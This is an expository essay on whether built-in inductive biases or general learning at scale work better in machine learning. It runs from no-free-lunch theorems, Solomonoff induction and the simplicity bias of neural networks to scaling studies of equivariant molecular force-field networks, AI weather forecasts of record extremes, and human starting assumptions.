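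Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David extend the idea to infinite lists with a quantity called the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner predicts whether a papaya is tasty by drawing a rectangle on a chart of colour and hardness and counting the papayas inside it as tasty. Rectangles can produce every labelling of some sets of four papayas but never of five, so the VC dimension is four. The number of examples needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to this dimension. If it is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every task on the list. The VC dimension can be infinite even for a family of curves with one adjustable parameter, such as waves whose parameter sets how fast they oscillate.

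However, Sutherland (2023) points out in *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch* that the hard task in this theorem depends on both the learner and the size of the training set. A learner that fails on a task with a thousand examples may succeed on the same task with a million. Antos and Lugosi make the same criticism of a family of such bounds. If the worst task can differ at each sample size, the bound doesn't show how quickly the error falls on any one task. It can hold even if the error falls exponentially fast on every task.

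### What unlimited data buys

The popular argument is about the long run, where the mathematics supports it much more strongly. Some learning rules are universally consistent, meaning that their error approaches the best possible error on every task as the data grows without limit. The best possible error is what remains even for an ideal predictor because of noise in the labels. Stone (1977) proved in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* that simple rules can be universally consistent.

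One of these rules is k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new example by majority vote among the k most similar examples in its data. According to *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020), when the inputs are lists of numbers, it is enough that k grows without limit while k as a share of the data shrinks to zero. The growth in k averages out the noise in individual labels, and the shrinking share keeps the voting examples close to the new one. Setting k to the square root of the number of examples satisfies both conditions. For example, k is 100 with 10,000 examples (1% of the data) and 1,000 with a million (0.1%).

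Universal consistency doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the amount of data a universally consistent learner needs can vary from task to task, with no upper limit. It proves part of the popular argument for a single task with a fixed set of inputs. A universally consistent learner eventually overtakes any rival whose wrong assumptions leave it with a higher error. It also ends up at least as accurate as people, if they judge from the same inputs and the examples are drawn independently from the situations it will face. The proof doesn't show whether anyone can get enough data. Nearest neighbours already has this guarantee, but it is still a poor way to recognise objects from raw pixels.

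Nobody can promise in advance how much data is enough. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, considered any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly. An example is 1 divided by the number of digits in the sample size, which is still 1/13 at a trillion examples. Devroye proved that for every learning rule there is a task on which, at infinitely many sample sizes, the rule's error exceeds the best possible error by more than the corresponding number in the sequence. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that the bad task here stays the same as the data grows. Adding data therefore doesn't remove the difficulty the way it can with Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's task.

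A learner can have a guaranteed speed only if the task meets some condition. A common one is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar answers. Suppose the task is to predict a number from d inputs, and the true relationship has smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. With smoothness 1 it has a well-defined slope everywhere, with smoothness 2 the slope itself changes at a well-defined rate, and so on. For the hardest relationships of that smoothness, the best achievable squared error, above the noise, shrinks in proportion to

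n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

where n is the number of examples. With s = 1 and two inputs, the exponent is −2/4, or −1/2, so halving the error takes 2² = 4 times the data. With ten inputs it takes 2⁶ = 64 times. With 100 inputs the exponent is −2/102, or −1/51, and halving the error takes 2⁵¹ times the data, which is about two million billion. A small photograph has thousands of inputs.

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality, and stronger assumptions can overcome it. If the relationship has smoothness 50 instead of 1, halving the error with 100 inputs again takes only four times the data. The same is true if the answer depends on just two of the 100 inputs and the learner knows which two. A correct assumption of this kind improves the scaling law's exponent as well as its coefficient.

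Sutherland warns that bounds like these tend to describe extreme worst cases and may have little bearing on the problems people actually meet. Language models support this. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.28 for data is roughly what the formula gives for five inputs at smoothness 1, yet their models predict each token from a long stretch of earlier text, which is far more than five inputs. The comparison is loose because the loss for text isn't a squared error, but text is evidently much easier to learn than the worst case.

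### Real data has patterns

If real tasks were typical of all possible tasks, learning would fail. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue that real tasks are extremely atypical. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A few words of code can print a million ones, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list of results can print the outcomes of a million coin flips.

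Patterns are rare among all possible sequences because there are far fewer short programs than long sequences. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of sequences can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than themselves. For k = 21, that is about one in a million. A uniform average over all tasks is therefore almost entirely an average over tasks without patterns.

Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose n examples have random labels from two equally likely classes. A random guesser then has a loss of 1 bit per example. With high probability, any classifier whatsoever has a loss on those examples of at least

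1 − (K + 2 log₂ K + a small constant)/n,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier. The reason is that a good predictor can serve as a compressor. If a classifier predicts the labels well, then storing the classifier and a list of its mistakes takes less space than storing the labels. Random labels can't be compressed, so a classifier can only gain as much as it stores inside itself. One that takes 10,000 bits to describe can't get below about 0.99 bits per example on a million random labels.

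The argument can also be reversed to test whether real labels are random. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of data tables and on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They counted the bits needed for the compressed network, the code to run it, and the corrections to its predictions. In most cases the total was far below the size of the raw labels. They could reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the labels were random.

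Goldblum and colleagues tested how closely a network's built-in assumptions have to match the task. They took tables from areas such as airline delays and advertising clicks and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a convolutional network on these images, although such networks assume a spatial structure that tables lack. The network still predicted well on new rows. A mathematical bound based only on its training error and compressed size came close to explaining its error on new data, so a general preference for simple solutions could account for most of its success.

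A model can do well without being the best one available, though. Goldblum and colleagues cite a paper by Grinsztajn and others on why tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tables. The convolutional network learned despite its wrong assumptions, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they hurt its performance.

The evidence that real data is simple is also subject to a selection effect, because researchers mostly publish datasets in which somebody expected to find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues can accept this. They claim only that the problems people care about have shared structure, and a learner's failure on tasks that nobody wants to solve doesn't matter much.

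Data produced by a short program can still be too hard to learn, however. Encryption software can turn a short key into a long stream of digits that looks random. The stream has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the key and the software are a short description of it, but no known practical method can learn to predict it. So real tasks must also be simple in a way that practical learners can find with the computing they have.

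### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Around 1960, Ray Solomonoff devised a learner that assumes little more than that some program generates the data. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. It then predicts what comes next by a weighted vote, and drops programs when new data contradicts them. It rules out nothing in advance that a computer could produce, so its preference for short programs is a very pure example of a soft bias.

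Solomonoff also proved a bound on the learner's total error when the data is a sequence of zeros and ones whose probabilities come from a program of K bits. The total error is the sum of the squared differences between the learner's predicted probabilities and the true ones over the whole infinite sequence. Its expected value is at most K × ln 2, or about 0.7K. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the expected total is below 700, and the expected average over the first million predictions is below 0.0007. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so there is no curse of dimensionality for data whose probabilities come from a short program.

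This is the best theoretical support for a learner with very few assumptions, but no computer can run it. Running it would require determining which of infinitely many programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and no program can do that in every case. Nor can any predictor that a computer can run succeed on all computable sequences. For any such predictor, somebody can write a program that simulates it and always outputs the opposite of the symbol it predicts. The predictor is then wrong every time, even though a fairly short program generates the sequence.

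The ideal learner also depends on a choice of programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, and someone could design a language in which a single instruction produces a very complicated sequence. For general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters with enough data, but with little data it can change which explanation counts as simplest. So the choice of language is also an inductive bias, and logic alone doesn't determine it.

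Sutherland mentions that some computable learners are always at least as good as any other, up to constants, but the constants are so large that these learners are impractical. Sutton counts on computing, but with any feasible amount of it, a learner can do far less than an ideal one could.

### Simplicity in neural networks

Experiments can show whether ordinary neural networks have anything like Solomonoff's preference. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more than a much smaller one did.

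GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. They had these models generate ten-symbol sequences of zeros and ones. Repetitive sequences, such as all zeros or alternating zeros and ones, came out exponentially more often than irregular ones. Trained models had an even stronger preference. Wolpert proved that an untrained model's predictions of the next symbol must be right exactly half the time when averaged over every possible sequence. The predictions can still be right more often than that on simple sequences. But repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity, and an untrained model that tends to repeat itself is very different from one that searches for short programs.

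Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of a network's preference for simple functions to test its effect. They used functions that take seven bits and return a yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They gave a network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up vastly more often than complicated ones. Drawing the parameters from a wider range weakened this preference without changing the network's structure.

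They then trained networks on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. They compared these networks with a learner that had no preference and chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples. This learner did no better than chance. The network with the strong preference did much better than the one with the weakened preference when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated.

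Even with the weakened preference, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To keep complicated functions from outweighing the simple ones, the probability of each function has to halve with each extra bit. The standard network's preference came close to this rate, so all levels of complexity were about equally likely overall. The weakened preference fell short, and the network mostly found functions that were more complicated than the true one.

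In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues compared a soft bias with a hard one by capping complexity and discarding any solution above the cap. When the cap was below the true function's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit even the training data. They did best when the cap matched that complexity exactly. As the cap rose further, the unbiased learner's error climbed steadily, but the error of the network with a strong preference for simple solutions hardly changed, so that network didn't need to be given the function's complexity in advance.

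Mingard and colleagues used seven-bit functions, a toy problem, because they could calculate the probabilities. They set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, when so many of the functions that fit the training data would fail on new examples. They do not claim to explain why one working network generalises better than another, which is the question that matters to somebody choosing between a flexible design and a structured one.

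### Soft biases instead of restrictions

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that designers should choose soft biases over hard ones, as Wilson also advised in his 2025 article. They argue that beliefs about how the world works shouldn't depend on how many examples someone has collected. If a complicated relationship is possible, it is just as possible when there are only 50 data points, so a small dataset is not, in principle, a reason to switch to a rigid model.

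They tested this on two image networks whose ranking depends on the amount of data. GoogLeNet is a fairly small convolutional network. ViT is a larger vision transformer, which has fewer hard assumptions about images. GoogLeNet did better on the small CIFAR collections and ViT did better on ImageNet, a much larger one, which is the kind of crossing that the popular argument predicts. Goldblum and colleagues then combined the two networks' outputs as

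c × ViT + (1 − c) × GoogLeNet,

with a penalty of λc² during training, so that the combination relied on GoogLeNet unless the data gave it good reason not to. The result matched the better network at both scales.

That favors flexible learners, but the combination performs well on small datasets because of GoogLeNet, whose convolutions people designed. It shows that a designer can add correct structure to a flexible system without limiting what the system can eventually learn, which is hardly a reason to leave the structure out.

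Using data to choose between designs also takes fewer examples than one might expect. Goldblum and colleagues imagine a researcher who tries 100 million models and keeps the one with the lowest error on 20,000 examples set aside for the purpose. With so many candidates, the winner might simply have been lucky. But they calculate that, with more than 99% probability, its true error is within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. The margin is small because it again depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, and 100 million candidates amount to only about 27 bits. Training them all, however, would take a great deal of computing.

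Current networks can't represent every simple solution either. Even a standard transformer, which people regard as highly flexible, does a fixed amount of computation for each input. Goldblum and colleagues note that this prevents it from carrying out many short algorithms that need more steps. A longer chain of written reasoning gives the model more steps, but still a finite number.

### How specific the assumptions must be

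Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that every learner has to use some prior knowledge of its task, and Ben David (2024) still teaches that there can be no best learner. Goldblum and colleagues think the no-free-lunch theorems should not influence which biases people build in. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what counts as prior knowledge. A preference for simple explanations is an assumption, and it would be a bad one in a world of random labels, but it isn't knowledge of chess or any other particular task.

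The theorems rule out learning from data alone. This doesn't refute Sutton's recommendation, because the search and learning methods he wants to keep already favor some solutions over others, whether or not anyone intended that. The theorems leave open whether a single learner could do well on nearly all the tasks people care about. That depends on how much structure those tasks share, and averaging over tasks that never occur can't settle it.

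Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a middle position. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate models. The assumptions are in the candidates, so the method itself can be completely general. Cross-validation is justified in a way that anti-cross-validation is not, because it can be expected to pick one of the better candidates, whatever they are. If all the candidates are bad, it will still pick a bad one.

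The no-free-lunch theorems give people no special advantage over machines. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that the theorems apply to everyday human reasoning, which may not follow any fixed rule from data to conclusions. If it does follow one, there are tasks at which people fail too. Either way, a general learner that does well on most real tasks could still do worse on each of them than a learner whose assumptions fit that task exactly.

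## The case that correct built-in structure keeps paying at scale

In the worked example, the learner with exactly right assumptions stayed ahead at every dataset size. Physics offers real tasks where such assumptions are possible, because some regularities in nature are exact as far as anyone can tell. For example, the laws that govern a molecule have no preferred direction in space, so rotating the molecule doesn't change how its atoms act on one another. Sutton advised against building in symmetries like this one. Researchers can test his advice by training molecular models with and without the symmetry and comparing how fast their errors fall.

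### A rotated molecule and its forces

To simulate how a molecule moves, a computer needs the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are too slow for large systems or long simulations, so chemists train neural networks to imitate the results. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) review these networks in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*. A typical network takes the type and position of every atom and predicts the molecule's total energy and the force on each atom.

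Suppose the force on one hydrogen atom in a water molecule points east. If someone turns the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, its energy stays the same, and the force on that atom keeps its strength but now points north. A network is equivariant if its design guarantees that its outputs follow the input in this way, for every molecule and every rotation. In symbols,

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

where x is the molecule, g is a rotation and f(x) is the set of predicted forces. Rotating the molecule before the prediction gives the same result as rotating the prediction afterwards. An ordinary network has no such guarantee. It can predict the right forces for a molecule in one orientation and the wrong ones for the same molecule in another.

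One way to build the symmetry in as a hard bias is to give the network only distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule turns. Another way is to have the network store vectors that turn with the molecule, and to use only operations that preserve this behaviour in every layer. More elaborate versions add higher-order tensors, which describe in finer detail how an atom's neighbours are spread over different directions.

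Even a correct hard bias can restrict a network and slow it down. Neural networks get much of their flexibility from non-linear functions, but *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that most of these don't respect rotations. An equivariant network can apply them only to quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. Otherwise, it has to rely on special products of its vectors and tensors, which are complicated and slow to compute.

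A designer can still teach an ordinary network the symmetry. One method is data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the forces rotated to match. Another is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as the network's predictions depart from the symmetry. Both methods encourage the network to respect the symmetry but don't guarantee that it will.

### Scaling laws for four architectures

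In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures and tested them on 27,000 others. In all four, each atom has a list of numbers, and every layer updates the list using messages from nearby atoms. The networks differ in the geometry that the messages can express.

To compare them fairly, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had to count computing carefully. The rule of 6 × N × D operations holds for an ordinary network, with D now counting atoms instead of tokens, but equivariant networks do more arithmetic per parameter. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore measured κ, the number of operations per parameter in one forward pass for one atom, and used

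C = 3κND.

For the ordinary network, κ is about 2, which gives the usual factor of 6. They also recorded training hours on identical graphics cards, because these cards run equivariant operations less efficiently and a count of operations may not show this.

They took the lowest test error any run reached at each amount of computing and fitted a power law to those points. The last column below shows what the fitted exponents imply.

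| Network | Geometry it uses | Data exponent | Size exponent | Computing exponent | Fall in error with 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions, no rotation symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 2.7-fold |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 3.3-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 5.8-fold |
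| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 16-fold |

Halving the error takes about 130 times as much computing for the unconstrained network and less than six times as much for eSEN. Error also fell more steeply for networks with richer structure when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computing in hours, so the result holds even when slow hardware is taken into account.

At 10¹⁵ operations, the fitted curves give an error of 0.93 for the flexible, unconstrained network and 0.70 for eSEN, and the gap widens as computing increases. If these curves continued indefinitely, the unconstrained network would never catch up.

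It is less clear whether symmetry itself causes the improvement. EGNN and GemNet-OC both have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents differ considerably. GemNet-OC processes four atoms at a time, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also allowed it up to 50 neighbours per atom instead of 30. eSEN was already fully equivariant, but its exponent improved further when they raised its maximum tensor order from 2 to 4.

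A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and rotation symmetry accounts for only three of them. In the formula for smooth relationships, the exponent depends on the number of inputs, and going from 60 to 57 would barely change it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that existing theory doesn't explain such a large effect. The more elaborate equivariant designs also describe geometry in more detail, which may matter more than the symmetry alone.

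They also tested whether substitutes that needed less computing could improve the unconstrained network's exponent. One, a symmetry penalty, compared the network's predictions on five random rotations of each molecule with the correctly rotated answers. The data exponent rose slightly, the size exponent fell, and the computing exponent stayed the same. Since each molecule required six passes instead of one, reaching a given error took about six times the computing. Averaging a trained network's predictions over several rotations improved the coefficient but not the exponent, and the benefit levelled off after a few rotations.

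In another test, they trained on only 1% of the molecules, going through them 100 times. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network followed its power law at first and then overfitted. Training on rotated copies restored the original law, again with an exponent of about 0.14. So augmentation substituted for fresh data, but it didn't make the network improve any faster than fresh data would have. eSEN kept its steeper slope under the same conditions, and its lead continued to grow.

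These experiments are small by current standards. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh enlarged each network until it filled the memory of one graphics card, which limited eSEN to 3.7 million parameters and the unconstrained network to 79 million. By the 6ND rule, the largest unconstrained run used about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the number used to train Chinchilla.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also set the loss floor to zero when fitting the computing curves, because no theory gives its value. Separate fits put it near zero for every architecture, but a small floor might only become visible at larger scales, where it would flatten the steepest curve first. The researchers left out plain transformers, which were unstable when enlarged. The exponent of 0.142 therefore describes one unconstrained design, and a better one might improve faster.

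### Transformers on colliding objects

An earlier study, *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant version that otherwise follows the standard design closely. Both networks had to predict the motion of solid objects that fall and collide. Each simulated scene contained three to ten objects. The networks received the objects' shapes and positions at two moments and predicted where every corner point would be at a third.

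They varied the computing from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, with practically unlimited data, and obtained

standard transformer: loss = 1.03 × C^(−0.268)

equivariant transformer: loss = 0.14 × C^(−0.236).

The equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the standard transformer at every compute budget tested. Its coefficient was better, but its exponent was, if anything, slightly worse. Taken literally, the two formulas imply that the standard transformer would catch up at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. However, the 95% confidence intervals for the exponents overlap (0.213 to 0.284 for the standard transformer, 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one), so the lead could just as well be constant or growing. Lavie and colleagues also describe evidence that equivariance may trade a slightly worse exponent for a much better coefficient.

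Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the computing at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant transformer's lead grew as data became scarcer. Training the standard transformer on rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the examples closed this gap, provided the model went through the small dataset thousands of times. When every example was new, the copies made no difference and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead.

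Brehmer and colleagues found that, with plentiful data, a standard transformer never caught up with an equivariant model at any computing budget they tried. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite this work as showing that ordinary networks with augmentation can match equivariant ones given sufficient computing, but that match occurred with scarce data and at a single computing budget.

Their measure of computing favours the equivariant transformer, though. They counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant model's software was less efficient. On the fitted curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times the computing to halve its loss. A tenfold difference in speed could therefore cancel most of the equivariant model's lead until somebody wrote faster software for it.

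The standard transformer also had built-in structure. It treated the pieces of each object as an unordered set, so their order couldn't affect the prediction. Both transformers also moved each object as a rigid whole, which Brehmer and colleagues added because it substantially improved performance in early tests. The experiment therefore compares a model with substantial built-in structure to one with even more.

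In both this experiment and the molecular one, the equivariant networks were ahead throughout the range tested, but the results differ on whether the lead grew. In the molecular experiment, the equivariant networks had better exponents for both data and size. With colliding objects, equivariance raised the data exponent from 0.379 to 0.734 but lowered the size exponent from 0.909 to 0.348, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the size exponent may be lower because their equivariant model can express free fall with very few parameters, but not collisions, so reducing the error further takes a much larger model.

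### Successful models that drop equivariance

Some of the best-known scientific models have nevertheless moved away from equivariance. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, relies on augmentation instead. Wang and colleagues (2024) made the same choice in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, a paper on generating the three-dimensional shapes a small molecule can take. According to Brehmer and colleagues, both teams found that equivariant designs offered no benefit.

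Apple's SimpleFold (2025) predicted protein structures using general-purpose transformer blocks, without the specialised parts of the AlphaFold programs. Its results were competitive with theirs, but it learned from millions of structures that earlier, more specialised programs had predicted. Some of those programs' knowledge could therefore have reached SimpleFold through its training data.

The Orb models predict forces without equivariance. Creed and colleagues report that one version of Orb-v3 can match equivariant networks on several material properties with much less computation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results don't apply directly to Orb, because its developers first train it to repair randomly disturbed structures, and the scaling experiment included no such stage.

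These successes show that excellent results don't require equivariance, but they include no exponents and no comparison with an equivariant model given the same data, effort and computing. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026). Their model, PET, uses a transformer to process each atom's neighbourhood and has no built-in rotation symmetry. They trained a version with 730 million parameters on three large collections of materials data.

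On a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable, PET and eSEN were both right 97.7% of the time. PET predicted heat conduction from atomic vibrations more accurately, with an error of 0.119 against eSEN's 0.170. Bigi and colleagues averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations for these tests, though this noticeably affected only the shapes of the predicted structures. They also trained a smaller version on molecules. Its energy errors were lower than eSEN's on all seven test sets, and its force errors were lower on five.

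PET made up for its lack of built-in symmetry partly by training longer. It made three times as many passes through the molecular data as eSEN, but each pass took less computing, so Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same.

This seriously challenges an extrapolation from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents, which would put eSEN far ahead at larger scales. An unconstrained network with a better design can evidently keep up, at least on these benchmarks. But Bigi and colleagues compared finished models trained in different ways and didn't fit scaling laws, so their results can't show which design improves faster. Creed and colleagues discuss both sides and regard the choice between built-in and learned equivariance as an open debate. They also note that the efficiency gains from equivariance often disappear in comparisons that account for the extra parameters it adds.

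### Which symmetries a network can learn

Bigi and colleagues dropped rotation symmetry but kept several other assumptions. PET's predictions don't depend on the molecule's position or on the order in which a file lists its atoms. PET is also built on the assumption that each atom interacts mainly with its neighbours. To explain why rotation is different, Bigi and colleagues estimated how many altered copies of a structure a network would have to see to learn each symmetry from examples. They assumed that predictions can change substantially when an atom moves by 0.1 ångströms (a hundred-billionth of a metre).

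| Symmetry | Copies needed for each structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion, which reverses every coordinate | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifts in position, inside a repeating box 10 ångströms wide | About 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

The figure for rotation comes from a sphere with a radius of 4 ångströms, roughly the distance to the furthest atom that matters much. Its surface area is about 200 square ångströms, or 20,000 patches of 0.1 by 0.1 ångströms. A large dataset already contains similar arrangements of atoms in many orientations, so a network gets many of these examples without anyone adding rotated copies, but no dataset could cover all the possible orderings of 30 atoms.

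The estimates are rough, but they explain why researchers can disagree about whether to build in rotational symmetry, while nearly all of them build in the fact that the order of atoms doesn't matter. A practical amount of extra data and computing can replace some correct assumptions, but replacing others would take more than anyone could obtain.

Energy conservation is a harder case. In nature, the forces on a molecule's atoms follow from how its energy changes as they move. A network can be built to follow this rule by predicting the energy and calculating the forces from it. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster, but those forces need not conserve energy, so a simulated molecule could heat up with no source of heat. Bigi and colleagues found that these faster networks often did worse in practical use, even when their errors on test data were as low or lower. Although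 the researchers argue for dropping a different physical law, they recommend direct forces mainly as a first stage of training, before switching to forces that conserve energy.

### Conditions outside the training data

A built-in symmetry applies to every input, but a learned one is reliable only on inputs like those in the training data. Suppose a network has learned that a molecule's position doesn't matter, but only from examples within a few ångströms of one point. Bigi and colleagues point out that what it learned would not carry over to coordinates outside that range. This difference won't show up on a benchmark whose test cases resemble the training data.

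Weather forecasting shows why the difference matters. Conventional programs step physical equations for air, heat and moisture forward in time. Models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi instead learn from decades of weather data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they have beaten leading physics-based systems on many standard measures.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at heat, cold and wind that broke previous records. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had smaller errors on these events than the learned models at nearly every forecast length. The learned models tended to forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat, and their errors were larger when the temperature broke the record by more.

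Whether learned or physics-based forecasts rank higher therefore depends on which days are scored. Ordinary days dominate an average score, and a learned model has trained on many similar days. The physical equations still apply at temperatures that no weather station has recorded. But physics-based forecasts also rely on approximations, such as those for clouds too small for the program's grid, so they aren't guaranteed to work in new conditions either. More years of past weather data would help learned models with rare events, but in a warming climate some future heat will exceed anything in the historical record.

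In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) makes the much broader claim that scale has an advantage only in stable conditions, such as the fixed rules of Go, and that Sutton's lesson therefore applies only there. He argues that simple models are better where the underlying relationships change, as in medicine and finance.

One of his tests used records of 68,546 stays in intensive care. He trained two models on data from 2008 to 2014 to predict which patients would die, then applied them to later years without retraining. He scored each model by the probability that it ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. A neural network's score fell from 0.954 on the training period to 0.760 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Logistic regression with nine features chosen by experts went from 0.733 to 0.739.

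Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because its score was more stable. But the neural network still scored higher in the later years, and its worst score in any period, 0.740, was higher than the simple model's worst, 0.716. Part of the neural network's decline may also be due to overfitting rather than a change in hospitals. A hospital might have good reasons to prefer a predictable model, but these results don't show that the simple model predicted deaths better.

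The same scoring rule affects his survey of 15 fields. He classified each field as stable or changing and found that the kind of model he expected to win did so in 13. For the changing fields, he counted a simple model as the winner if its performance declined less, even if the complex model remained more accurate. He describes the survey as exploratory, and his selection rules excluded fields such as language modelling where complex models clearly win.

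He counts weather forecasting among the stable fields because the laws of physics don't change. He didn't require stable fields to pass a strict test on later or different conditions. The results on record-breaking weather show a gap in this classification, because even when the laws stay fixed, the conditions people need predicted can move outside the training data.

### When structure is exact, approximate or wrong

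Whether an assumption is correct depends on the network's input. Gravity pulls objects downwards, so rotation symmetry would be wrong for Brehmer and colleagues' scenes if the input included only the objects. They made the symmetry exact by including the direction of gravity in the input and rotating it along with everything else. A chemist modelling a molecule in an electric field would have to do the same with the field's direction.

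Exact symmetry can also cause problems. Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium, which can form a highly symmetric crystal that is unstable at low temperatures. The forces on each atom in this crystal cancel exactly, so a program that starts there and uses an equivariant network's forces to search for a stable structure never moves the atoms. PET's small errors in symmetry pushed the search towards a stable arrangement. The equivariant network's forces are correct, and the problem comes from how the search uses them. However, PET's errors can also make software misidentify the symmetry of a stable crystal.

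The assumption that atoms respond only to their neighbours is an approximation that makes large simulations practical. It often works well because distant influences tend to be weak, but electrically charged atoms can affect each other over long distances. Creed and colleagues describe work by Yue and others in which models that make this assumption predicted the properties of a liquid accurately but failed for its vapour and for small clusters of molecules. Inside a liquid, an atom has neighbours on every side and distant influences largely average out, so the approximation can look exact if researchers test it only under those conditions.

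In another of Creed and colleagues' examples, a network with a single message-passing layer gives each atom information only about its nearest neighbours. Training on more molecules doesn't remove this limit, so the network's error can't fall below a certain level, as with the partly wrong structured learner in the worked example. Adding layers or letting distant atoms exchange information relaxes the restriction but usually requires more computing.

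The formulas that chemists used before neural networks were even more restrictive. Many treated a chemical bond roughly as a spring, whose stiffness experts adjusted for each kind of molecule. These formulas are fast, but according to Bigi and colleagues their simplicity fundamentally limits their accuracy. Flexible networks trained on quantum-mechanical results have become more accurate, much as Sutton's account would predict. The spring was a convenient guess about how energy depends on distance, and networks could improve on it by learning that relationship from data. They can't improve on rotation symmetry this way, because the best they can do is learn to obey it.

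## The case that human learning depends on strong starting assumptions

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so a designer can build that fact into a neural network. Many cognitive scientists think people start with similarly useful assumptions about everyday life. On this view, a child can learn a word from a few examples because she already expects the world to contain solid objects, people with goals, and causes and effects. If so, human learning is evidence of how far a learner with strong starting assumptions can get with little data.

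### Objects, agents and causes

Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) set out this view in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. Infants expect objects to persist when out of sight and not to pass through one another, and they expect other people to pursue goals. Lake and colleagues argue that children use these ideas to build models of what causes what, and that finding patterns in data is a poor substitute. They take no position on whether infants are born with these ideas or learn them very early.

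One of their examples is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DQN, a DeepMind network that learned from the pixels on the screen, practised for about 924 hours but scored less than a tenth as much as the human benchmark, a professional tester who had practised for two hours. A person who knows the game can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would have to train again.

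In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed people and programs one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20 drawn by somebody else. People made errors 4.5% of the time and a convolutional network 13.5%. A program that assumed that people draw characters as a series of pen strokes, and had learned what strokes usually look like from 30 other alphabets, made errors 3.3% of the time. A program with the right assumptions slightly outperformed people, though only on handwriting.

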